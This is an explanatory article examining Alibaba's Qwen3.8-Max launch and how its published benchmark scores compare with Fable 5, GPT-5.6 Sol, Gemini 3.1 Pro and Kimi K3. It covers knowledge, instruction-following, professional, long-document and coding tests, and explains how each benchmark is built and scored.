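# Qwen3.8-Max benchmark results against Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3

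## What did Alibaba release, and which models did it compare?

Qwen3.8-Max is a large language model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Alibaba's Qwen team launched it on 3 August 2026 and published its scores on more than 80 tests alongside those of leading American models. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Biggest AI Model With Performance Rivaling Anthropic* (2026), Alibaba claimed to be on par with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and showed results comparable to, and sometimes better than, those of Anthropic's Fable 5. Whether the scores support that claim depends largely on which models Alibaba chose to compare and how it ran the tests.

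### From the preview to the weights

Alibaba first showed the model on 19 July, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and ranked it "second only to Fable 5" in a post on X. Feng (2026) reported the claim that evening in *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5*, for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Customers could immediately try a preview build through Alibaba's Token Plan subscription and through Qoder and QoderWork, two of its AI agent platforms. They paid a tenth of the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*.

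The post included no scores, according to SiliconANGLE's same-day report, *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claims it’s second only to Claude Fable 5* (2026). Two days later, Alibaba had still given no details of the architecture, training data or release schedule, according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). 董, in *阿里新旗舰模型Qwen3.8预览*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, noted that Alibaba had not given the licence terms either.

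Alibaba claimed that its model was second only to Anthropic's Fable 5. That would put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less than two weeks old, and Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI had launched three days before. The claim to beat those two models is the bolder one, and Alibaba published nothing on 19 July that would let a reader check it.

Alibaba's Qwen team published two large tables of scores in a launch post on 3 August, when Alibaba opened the model to developers through its API, which lets other companies send requests to the model from their own software and pay per use. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), a page from the maker of an AI browser, gives an English translation of the post and marks the figures as unverified. Its copy of the first table exactly matches the one on Qwen's own download page for the model, which is a fair reason to trust its copy of the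 second.

Alibaba did not repeat the July claim in the text of that post or in the press release of the same day. In the press release, Alibaba (2026) named no rival models and cited Qwen3.8-Max's places on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers. The ranking against Fable 5 therefore predates the scores, and Alibaba never said which scores it was based on.

Alibaba released the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, the following week. Qwen's news list on GitHub dates them to 12 August, while *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, from 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), gives 13 August. Time zones probably explain the difference, and probably also why *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the launch itself to 2 August. Alibaba released a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 14 August.

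This was a change of policy for Alibaba. It had offered its earlier Max models, the largest in each Qwen generation, only as a paid service, and had released weights only for smaller models.

### The model and its two versions

Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, about six times as many as the 397-billion-parameter model that led the Qwen3.5 generation in February and whose design it follows. According to the model card, the technical description Qwen published with the weights, each of the model's 92 layers contains 512 "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters. For each token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long, a layer selects ten of these experts and adds one that always runs. The model so uses 95 billion parameters per token, or 4 percent of the total, and costs far less to run than if it used them all. Kimi K3 also uses this design, called a mixture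 of experts.

The layers also differ in their attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the rest of the text. Standard attention needs about four times as much computing when a text doubles in length. Three of every four layers in Qwen3.8-Max instead use Gated DeltaNet, a variant whose computing needs grow only in proportion to the length, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026). That saving matters because Alibaba advertises the model for long-horizon tasks, which take hours or days, or hundreds of steps.

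Alibaba charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so a request with 100,000 tokens of documents and a 10,000-token answer costs 26 cents. Input that its servers have stored from an earlier request costs $0.25 per million tokens.

The model has two versions. The hosted model, Qwen3.8-Max, runs on Alibaba's servers. It accepts text, images and video, includes built-in tools, and can answer with or without reasoning first. Its default context, the amount of material it can take in at once, is one million tokens. The open checkpoint, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which anyone may download, accepts only text and always reasons before answering. Its native context is 262,144 tokens. According to the model card, users can extend this to about a million, but DeepLearning.AI reports that the open checkpoint does not support the full million.

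The licence also limits how open the model is. It permits commercial use, modification and resale, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. A company needs separate permission from Qwen if it sells access to models or AI work assistants and its group takes in more than $50 million over twelve months.

The open checkpoint's download page lists the same scores that Alibaba had published for the hosted model nine days earlier, still under the heading "Qwen3.8-Max". Alibaba gave no separate measurements for the downloadable version.

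### The four rivals

Anthropic released **Claude Fable 5** on 9 June 2026. It is a closed model, so customers can use it as a service but cannot download it. In July, Feng described it as Anthropic's most capable widely released model, but by the time of Alibaba's launch, Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 5, which did better on some tests.

**GPT-5.6 Sol** is also a closed model, from OpenAI. It was released within two days of 8 July alongside two weaker models, Terra and Luna, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). It was OpenAI's top public model that summer.

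**Gemini 3.1 Pro** is a closed model from Google's Pro tier, which sits above the cheaper Flash models. A preview of it had already ranked above Alibaba's previous flagship in an earlier DeepLearning.AI article, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, so it was no longer new by August. It was also easier to beat than the other three models. On 17 July, six companies had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, and Google was not one of them.

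**Kimi K3**, Moonshot's flagship, is the only one of the four with open weights, which anyone may download and run under a licence. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and released the weights about two weeks before Alibaba did. According to Nusca (2026), in *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and is slightly larger than Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba is both a competitor of Moonshot and an investor in it.

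All five models now have successors. Alibaba released an upgraded snapshot, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, as TechNode reported, and then Qwen4-Max. Its rivals have since released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Gemini 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How to read the scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. SkillsBench, in Alibaba's first table, has 87 tasks, so each task is worth a little over one point out of 100 and a one-point lead means very little. Alibaba also included *in-house benchmarks*, which it wrote and ran itself. The notes to the first table identify five, including QwenSWEBench for software engineering.

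Many of the tests are *agentic*, meaning that the model uses tools to work through a task over many steps. This requires a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools and returns their results so it can take the next step. On SkillsBench, the Qwen team ran the two Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, and its own models in OpenCode. A difference between two models' scores can therefore come from the harness as well as the model.

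*Reasoning effort* is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, and it affects both quality and cost. Qwen3.8-Max can be set to low, medium or xhigh (the default). Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning on hard agentic work. At the output price, using all of them would cost about $1.57, not including the answer. In the first table, Alibaba labels GPT-5.6 Sol "max", the name of a reasoning-effort setting, but gives no such label for Fable 5.

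Models do not give the same answer every time, so testers often repeat a task. The notation *avg@k* means the average score over k attempts, and *pass@1* means the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt. Qwen3.8-Max's result on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer's command line, is an avg@10, so a model that solves a task in seven of ten attempts gets 0.7 for that task. For ClawEval-MM, one of the visual-agent tests in the second table, Alibaba also gives a score under pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Scores under the two rules are not comparable, because a model that solves a task half the time has an expected score of 0.5 under avg@3 but 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, under pass@3.

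A *fallback* occurs when Fable 5's safeguards pass a request to a weaker Claude model. If the safeguards diverted five of a benchmark's 100 tasks, the weaker model would produce those five results, but the table would still list them under Fable 5's name. Qwen warns in a note that Fable 5's results "may involve fallbacks" but gives no count, so a reader cannot tell which rows, if any, were affected or by how much.

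### Which models the tables include

The first of Alibaba's two tables compares Qwen3.8-Max on text, coding and agentic work with Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 (another Anthropic model, which ranked just behind Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index in July) and Alibaba's own Qwen3.7-Max. The second table, which covers images, video and computer use, adds Gemini 3.1 Pro and replaces Qwen3.7-Max with Qwen3.7-Plus. Qwen put only the first table on the model card, which makes sense because the downloadable version cannot process images.

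Not every model has a score in every row. These are the numbers of rows in which each one does, counting a row with half of a double score as filled:

| Model | Text, coding and agents (31 rows) | Images, video and computer use (55 rows) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 26 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no column | 51 |
| Kimi K3 | no column | no column |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 54 |
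| Claude Opus 5 | no column | no column |

The first table does not include Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Alibaba offered no evidence about how Qwen3.8-Max compares with it at programming in a terminal, answering science questions or reading long documents. According to the table's notes, Qwen used a preview version of Gemini when evaluating models on two benchmarks of professional knowledge, apparently as the grader. In Fable 5's column, the score for ScreenSpot Pro, a test of finding the right item on a computer screen, is one that Anthropic had published for a different model, Mythos Preview.

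Kimi K3 is the more surprising omission, because the press treated it as the main rival. Nusca wrote that Alibaba says its model "edges out" K3 on key benchmarks, and Bloomberg reported that it ranked higher on several. Yet K3 has no column in either of Alibaba's tables, and Alibaba does not mention it in the text of the launch post or the press release. The only model from another Chinese company that Alibaba names as a competitor in the post is Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which came second to Qwen3.8-Max in a simulation of running online shops for a year. Evidence on whether Qwen3.8-Max beat Kimi K3 therefore has to come from people who tested both.

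Alibaba may have left Claude Opus 5 out of its comparison because the model came out too late. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 4.8 fourth and did not list Opus 5 among the top models. By 3 August, SiliconANGLE was calling Opus 5 Anthropic's latest model, so Anthropic most likely released it in the two and a half weeks between. Alibaba could hardly have rerun dozens of benchmarks in that time, since some allow eight or twelve hours for a single attempt. But Opus 5 was already on Arena's leaderboards the day Qwen3.8-Max launched, and it ranked above Qwen3.8-Max for web interfaces.

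## How did Qwen3.8-Max score on knowledge, instructions and long documents?

Ten of the 31 rows in Alibaba's first table come under the heading "General Capabilities". Most of these benchmarks test a single written answer, so the choice of harness matters much less than it does for agentic tasks. Qwen3.8-Max falls well behind Fable 5 on hard academic knowledge and far ahead of it on obeying exact instructions. On professional questions the models are close. These are the scores that Qwen published, all out of 100:

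| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.6 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 43.6 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| IFBench | 82.8 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| HealthBench | 60.2 | no score | 55.3 |
| PLawBench | 73.2 | 70.2 | 72.3 |
| PRBench-Legal | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| PRBench-Finance | 58.3 | 55.8 | 55.5 |
| $OneMillion-Bench | 52.5 | 55.9 | 53.8 |
| MRCR v2, 256K, eight needles | 92.9 | no score | 93.8 |
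| LongBench v2 | 66.3 | no score | 67.1 |

### Science and hard knowledge

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. The questions come from a larger set of 448 that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field got 65 percent of the larger set right, while skilled non-experts got only 34 percent, even with more than half an hour online. The Diamond questions are those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

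Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from an independent testing company, includes a question about two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model has to pick an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. The shorter a state lasts, the less precisely its energy is defined. The energy of the shorter-lived state is uncertain by roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. A program finds the letter the model chose and compares it with the correct one.

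The leading models now score too close together on this test for it to distinguish them. GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5-point lead in Alibaba's table amounts to three questions, and Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, had already reached 92.4. Vals AI ran all five models itself and got 95.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 93.7 for Qwen3.8-Max, 93.2 for Fable 5 and 92.9 for Kimi K3, a difference of five questions between the best and worst. Qwen3.8-Max also used nearly three times as many tokens per question as GPT-5.6 Sol and took about four and a half minutes, compared with one minute for GPT-5.6 Sol.

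Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called it "clearly saturated" in May. A model that scores 92.6 misses only about 15 questions, and some of those may have disputed answers.

Models have much more room to improve on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104, according to recent research on how medieval readers pronounced Biblical Hebrew. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need an exact short answer. A grader model compares each reply with the known answer and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal.

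To make the exam hard for models, contributors first tried each question on several leading models of the time, and only questions the models failed went on to human reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. When Phan and colleagues tested the finished exam, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 2.7 percent correctly and its reasoning model o1 answered 8 percent.

Alibaba ran the exam both with and without tools. Without them, a model has only its training and reasoning to rely on. Fable 5 leads Qwen3.8-Max by 9.7 points, or about 240 questions if Alibaba used the full set, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads it by 3.6 points, or about 90. Even Claude Opus 4.8, at 45.7, did better than Qwen3.8-Max. Gaps this size on so many questions are unlikely to be due to luck. Any fallbacks probably lowered Fable 5's score, so its true lead may be larger. Qwen3.8-Max improved on its predecessor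 by only 2.2 points.

The Humanity's Last Exam result is strong evidence that Qwen3.8-Max is not level with Fable 5 in every area. It also carries more weight than the tie on GPQA Diamond, since Artificial Analysis (2026) counted Humanity's Last Exam for 12 percent of its Intelligence Index in June and GPQA for 6 percent.

### Following instructions

Qwen3.8-Max has its largest lead on IFBench, where it scored 19.3 points higher than Fable 5 and 10.1 higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. 华尔街见闻's launch-day article *性能与Anthropic Fable 5相当！阿里巴巴发布千问3.8-MAX，2.4万亿个参数，长程自动编程表现出色* listed IFBench among the benchmarks on which the model matched or beat Fable 5.

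The benchmark tests only whether a model follows exact constraints on its answer. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) took 300 requests that people had made to chatbots and added one or two constraints to each, drawn from 58 types. One constraint, for example, is to write two statements for every question. A short program checks this by counting the sentences, but it does not check whether the answer is useful or true.

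The program can mark strictly, or it can ignore the first and last lines and some formatting, so that an opening such as "Here is your answer" does not cause a correct reply to fail. Alibaba does not say which method it used.

Following instructions exactly is useful, for example when other software has to read a model's output. But developers can train for it directly without making a model better at much else. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small model of 8 billion parameters this way and raised its IFBench score from 28.9 to 45.9. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 54.7 after the same kind of training, when GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both far more capable in general, scored below 50.

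The training also lowered one model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, the trained models tended to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues noticed the same tendency in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model that they had not trained.

The lead is not new, either. Qwen3.7-Max had already scored 79.1, ahead of both American models, so the new model added only 3.7 points.

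Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from its Intelligence Index in June "due to saturation", meaning the test no longer separated the leading models well. This seems inconsistent with Alibaba's table, where the scores are far apart and Fable 5 fails more than a third of the test. Different settings or marking rules might explain the discrepancy. Either way, the 19-point gap is weak evidence of a better model overall.

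### Professional questions

Five rows cover questions of the kind that doctors, lawyers and financial analysts deal with. A good answer to such a question can take many forms, so the testers mark it with a *rubric*. An expert lists specific points that the answer should contain and mistakes that it should avoid, and gives each item a weight. A grader model then decides which items apply to the answer. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, used 10 to 30 items per task, with weights from −10 to +10. The basic formula is:

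score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ (total points available)

*$OneMillion-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the rubric for a task on life insurance reserves, the money an insurer sets aside for future claims. An answer earns 9 points for listing four older ways to calculate reserves, 7 for explaining one of them, 5 for noting that another ignores expenses, and 8 for explaining why insurers needed an allowance for high first-year costs. It loses 4 points if it leaves out the usual way to estimate reserves between valuation years. If these five items were the whole rubric, an answer that earned everything except the 5-point item but took the penalty would score (24 − 4) ÷ 29, or 69 percent. If the penalties exceed the points earned, the score is zero.

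The marking is fairly reliable but not exact. Akyürek and colleagues compared grader models with human experts on 101 tasks, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The best grader scored 0.61 against the experts, and two experts scored 0.59 against each other. A one-point lead on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

OpenAI's **HealthBench** has 5,000 conversations about health, with rubrics written by doctors. Qwen3.8-Max beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on it by 4.9 points, its clearest lead on professional questions. Alibaba gives no score for Fable 5. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) points out that a good average on this test can hide dangerous failures. Earlier models' worst-case results were about a third lower than their averages, and the models remained unreliable in emergencies.

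**PRBench**, from the data company Scale AI, has 500 legal and 600 financial tasks in English, written by 182 professionals. All three models scored 57.6 on the legal part. Qwen3.8-Max led by at least 2.5 points on the financial part, scoring 11.5 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max. The best model that Akyürek and colleagues tested in 2025 scored about 50 on each part. All three models beat that score but are still far from full marks.

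**PLawBench** deserves more caution, because employees of Alibaba, including members of the Qwen team, helped write it. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 850 questions in Chinese about Chinese law, with about 12,500 rubric items. Models advise confused clients, analyse cases and draft legal documents. One case concerns the ownership of lottery winnings and a couple who divorced on paper but kept living together. A grader gave one answer 76.5 points out of 80 without the rubric but 49 with it, because the answer missed a key fact, a step in the reasoning and a relevant statute.

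Qwen3.8-Max leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.9 points on this benchmark and Fable 5 by 3. It scored 14.3 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max, a larger gain than on any of the other nine tests. The gain may reflect better legal reasoning, but it could also come from training on the questions. Shi and colleagues published them in January and said that they aimed to use the benchmark to train models. Nothing shows that Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-Max on it, but a benchmark from the developer's own staff is weaker evidence than one from outside.

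On **$OneMillion-Bench**, Qwen3.8-Max trails Fable 5 by 3.4 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.3. The benchmark has 400 tasks in law, finance, healthcare, natural science and industry, half of them set in China. Yang and colleagues estimated how long a senior professional would need for each task, typically more than 20 hours, and multiplied that by the going wage. The total came to more than a million dollars, hence the name. Penalties go down to −20, so a serious error can cancel out several good points. Many of the tasks call for finding sources on the web, but Alibaba does not say whether the models could search.

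Qwen3.8-Max is roughly level with both rivals on professional questions. It beat Qwen3.7-Max by at least 5.7 points on each of the five tests.

### Long documents

MRCR v2 tests whether a model can find one passage among several that are nearly alike. The model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short texts and makes some of the requests more than once. The repeated items are called "needles". In an eight-needle test, the user might ask for a riddle about cars eight times and get a different one each time, with letters, scenes and poems on other subjects in between. The model then has to reproduce one of the riddles, such as the sixth, word for word.

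The model must also begin its answer with a given string of random letters. In OpenAI's version of the test, a reply without the string scores zero (Mai and Attia, 2025, *HELM Long Context*). A program compares any other reply with the original text and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. A model that copies out the fifth riddle by mistake therefore gets only a little credit, for any wording that riddle shares with the correct one.

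Alibaba used conversations of up to 256,000 tokens, or nearly 200,000 English words. Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.9, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and well ahead of Opus 4.8, which scored 83.2. Models have improved a great deal at this kind of task. The best model that Mai and Attia tested in September 2025 scored the equivalent of 25.6, on shorter texts. But Alibaba's test covers only about a quarter of the one million tokens of context it advertises, so the result does not support that figure.

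*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tests understanding as well as retrieval, with 503 four-option questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. A model may have to name the killer in a detective novel, answer a question about a large codebase, or translate a little-known language using a vocabulary book. Human experts with a search function and 15 minutes per question got 53.7 percent right, and guessing would give 25 percent.

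Here Qwen3.8-Max scored 66.3, only one point more than Qwen3.7-Max. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Qwen3.8-Max by four questions and Opus 4.8, which scored 69.1, leads it by about 14. Neither lead is large enough to show which model is better. Bai and colleagues estimated that only about 3 percent of the questions are faulty, so most answers marked wrong are really wrong. The longest texts are too long for Qwen3.8-Max to process at once, and Alibaba does not say how it shortened them.

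Fable 5 has no score on either test, so Alibaba's figures cannot show whether Qwen3.8-Max matches it on long documents.

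## How did it score on coding?

Alibaba titled its launch post *A New Bar for Coding and Cowork*, and its first table opens with twelve coding benchmarks. In most of them, the model works much as a programmer would: it reads files, writes code, runs it and fixes what goes wrong. Qwen3.8-Max is about level with its rivals at jobs in a command line and slightly ahead of them at turning research papers into code. On large changes to existing software, it is well behind Fable 5. Qwen published these scores:

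| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 74.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.7 | 80.0 | 64.6 | 69.2 | 60.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 56.6 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 | 21.6 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 55.9 | no score | no score | 69.4 | 47.2 |
| FrontierSWE | 73.5 | 88.8 | no score | 70.0 | 40.7 |
| MLS-Bench-Lite | 41.0 | 49.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 | 31.7 |
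| PaperBench | 93.0 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 80.3 | 64.8 |
| AndroidBench | 75.1 | 84.5 | 74.0 | 69.8 | 56.5 |
| QwenSWEBench | 80.7 | 86.3 | 73.5 | 84.0 | 63.4 |
| QwenQoderBench | 58.4 | 63.1 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 36.8 |
| QwenReactBench | 1724 | 1770 | 1564 | 1694 | 1538 |
| QwenSVGBench | 1713 | 1690 | 1758 | 1648 | 1499 |

Qwen3.8-Max beats Fable 5 on three of the eleven tests where both have scores, GPT-5.6 Sol on six of ten, and Opus 4.8 on six of twelve. The React and SVG rows are ratings from head-to-head comparisons, and the other rows are scores out of 100.

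### Work in a terminal

Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer by typing commands. A task might be to compile a program, train a small model or repair a broken setup. The 89 tasks cover software engineering, system administration, security, data science, machine learning and scientific computing.

Each task has four parts, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The model gets a written instruction and a container, which is a sealed-off computer system with the files it needs. The testers have a reference solution, which proves that the task is possible, and a set of test programs, which check whether the task is done once the model has finished.

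Version 2.1 fixed 28 tasks from version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine had broken because online resources they relied on had changed, and eight did not allow enough time or computing power for a valid solution. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. One task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected a different dialect, Spark SQL. After the repairs, at least one model had solved every task.

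Qwen3.8-Max scored 86.6, two points above Fable 5 and 2.2 below GPT-5.6 Sol. These gaps are small enough that the three models are best treated as level. Each task is worth about 1.1 points, so each gap amounts to around two tasks. Both gaps are also within the margin of error on the public leaderboard, where Fable 5 has 83.8 percent, plus or minus 2.3, in Claude Code, according to an archived copy in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The choice of harness can make a much larger difference. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the benchmark, found that changing only the harness lowered an OpenAI model's score by up to 29.9 points.

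Alibaba left Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 out of its first table. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 66 percent on the leaderboard with either of two harnesses, 20 points below Alibaba's figure for Qwen3.8-Max. That gap is too large to be due to chance, though a difference in harness could account for part of it. Moonshot's own score for Kimi K3, as listed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is 88.3, slightly higher than Qwen3.8-Max's.

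When models all score between 84 and 89 on a test, there is little room to tell them apart. Snorkel AI also lists results for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder successor, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.6 percent of tasks and Fable 5 solved 34.1 percent. Alibaba's table has no result for Qwen3.8-Max on that version.

### Changes to existing software

SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, tests whether a model can make a substantial change to a program that other people wrote. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, built the tasks from real software projects, using the code as it stood just before programmers fixed a bug or added a feature. The model gets this code and a description of the change, and must produce a *patch*, a file that lists which lines to add, remove or replace. The programmers' own patches averaged 107 lines across four files.

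A patch succeeds if it passes two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code, so passing it shows that the change works. The second group already passed on the old code, so passing it again shows that the patch has not broken anything else. The benchmark score is the model's pass@1.

Deng and colleagues print one task in full. It comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every published book. Part of its software, BookWorm, looks up the details of new books, mainly from Amazon and the ISBNdb database. If those sources have poor data, the library can end up with placeholder entries such as "Book 978...". The task is to add Google Books as a fallback.

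The description has three parts. The first is an issue, written like the requests programmers post to each other, that explains the problem and the goal. The second is a list of requirements. For example, the software should look up a book on Google only if the book has a 13-digit ISBN, it was not found on Amazon, and the request has two particular settings switched on. If Google returns more than one book, the software must log a warning and save nothing, because it has no way to determine which book is right. The third part names the new functions, such as `fetch_google_book`, and the file they belong in.

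A solution has to change at least four files. The model must add Google Books to the list of accepted sources, write one function that requests a record from Google and another that converts it to Open Library's format, and connect both to the existing lookup. It must also change the code that fills in incomplete records so that it adds new identifiers without replacing the old ones.

The testers then apply the patch and run the tests. On the old code, tests of the new functions fail because the functions do not exist. On the new code, the tests check whether the software copies the title, authors and other details correctly, handles a record with no authors, and returns nothing if Google finds no match or more than one. A patch that used the first of several matches would fail the last check, and the task would count as unsolved even if everything else worked.

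The tests call functions by name, so a model that wrote a working function but named it `get_google_book` would fail. When Deng and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 only the issue, without the requirements and names, its score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent. SWE-bench Pro therefore tests how well a model carries out a detailed specification, and is a much weaker test of whether it can work out what a vague request means.

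On this benchmark, Fable 5 leads Qwen3.8-Max by 12.3 points, or about 90 tasks if Alibaba used all 731 in the public set. Qwen3.8-Max leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.1 points, or about 23 tasks on the same assumption, and trails Opus 4.8 by 1.5 points. Alibaba corrected tasks that it considered faulty and ran every model on the corrected set. This is fairer than copying scores from elsewhere, but these figures can't be compared directly with other published results, such as the 93.0 percent that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2 in November, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*.

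A weakness of the benchmark is that the programmers' real solutions are online, so a model could have been trained on them. Deng and colleagues chose public projects whose licences make it legally risky for a company to train a closed model on the code, but the licences can't prevent it.

DeepSWE deals with this by asking for code changes that nobody had made before. According to Epoch AI, its developer, the data company Datacurve, wrote 113 new tasks for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages and never submitted the solutions to those projects. The model also works without internet access.

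The tasks are also larger than those in SWE-bench Pro. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, one person's survey of all 113 tasks, gives a median description length of 273 words and a median reference solution of 612 added lines. A typical task has 38 hidden tests. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the benchmark's download page, these tests check only the program's behavior, so a model can name and arrange its functions as it likes. The testers copy the finished patch into a clean container before running the tests, so a model can't pass by tampering with its environment. Each attempt's main score is all or nothing.

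Datacurve argues that DeepSWE also grades solutions more accurately. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, the tests accepted 8 percent of wrong solutions and rejected 25 percent of correct ones. Datacurve has an interest in finding fault with a competing benchmark, and it says SWE-bench Pro's tasks change single files, while Deng and colleagues report an average of four. Even so, error rates that high could easily account for the three-point gap between Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol.

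Qwen3.8-Max looks much worse on DeepSWE. It scored 56.6 percent, which is 13.4 points below Fable 5 and 16.4 below GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 15 and 19 fewer tasks. theanonymousone's *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* reproduces the 20 June leaderboard, where Fable 5 has the same 70 percent, plus or minus 4 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 67 percent, and Moonshot reports 67.5 percent for Kimi K3. Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 percent, so Qwen3.8-Max ranks no higher than sixth, even though Alibaba ran it in two harnesses and reported the better score. In July, Alibaba had ranked the model second only to Fable 5.

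### Very large projects

FrontierSWE, from the company Proximal, contains the longest projects in the table. One task is to rewrite Git, the program most programmers use to track changes to code, in the language Zig. Another is to build a compiler that turns programs written in the language Lua into instructions a processor can run directly. When the benchmark came out, models worked for an average of 11 hours on each task and failed nearly all of them, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*.

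In one task, which the AI company Prime Intellect helped design, the model gets working code for one layer of an IBM language model and has to make it run faster. The testers compare the new code's output with that of a trusted version, using inputs the model has not seen. They time the new code only if the outputs match closely enough, and then compare its speed with that of a hidden, already optimised version. Two early attempts came close to that version's speed. Most of the others failed because the models could not make the code fast without slightly changing its results.

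Scores on FrontierSWE are usually partial, and the maximum varies by task. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the tasks and reports scores of 0.18 for the Git rewrite, 0.52 for the Lua compiler, zero for several others, and 1.16 for speeding up Pyright, a tool that checks Python code for errors. A plain average of these scores would depend heavily on each task's scale.

Alibaba's table therefore gives *dominance scores*, which compare a model's marks with those of other models on the same tasks. In its simplest form, such a score is:

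dominance = comparisons won ÷ comparisons made

If four models earn 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 on the Lua compiler, the second beats two of its three rivals, so it gets 67 percent for that task despite its mark of 0.5. Qwen3.8-Max's score of 73.5 therefore means, roughly, that its results were better than most others on the leaderboard, not that it completed 73.5 percent of the work.

A dominance score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding a weak model gives most of the others an easy win and raises their scores. Alibaba therefore recomputed the scores from the raw marks after adding its own model, as Moonshot had done in July, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Dominance scores from the two companies' tables are not comparable.

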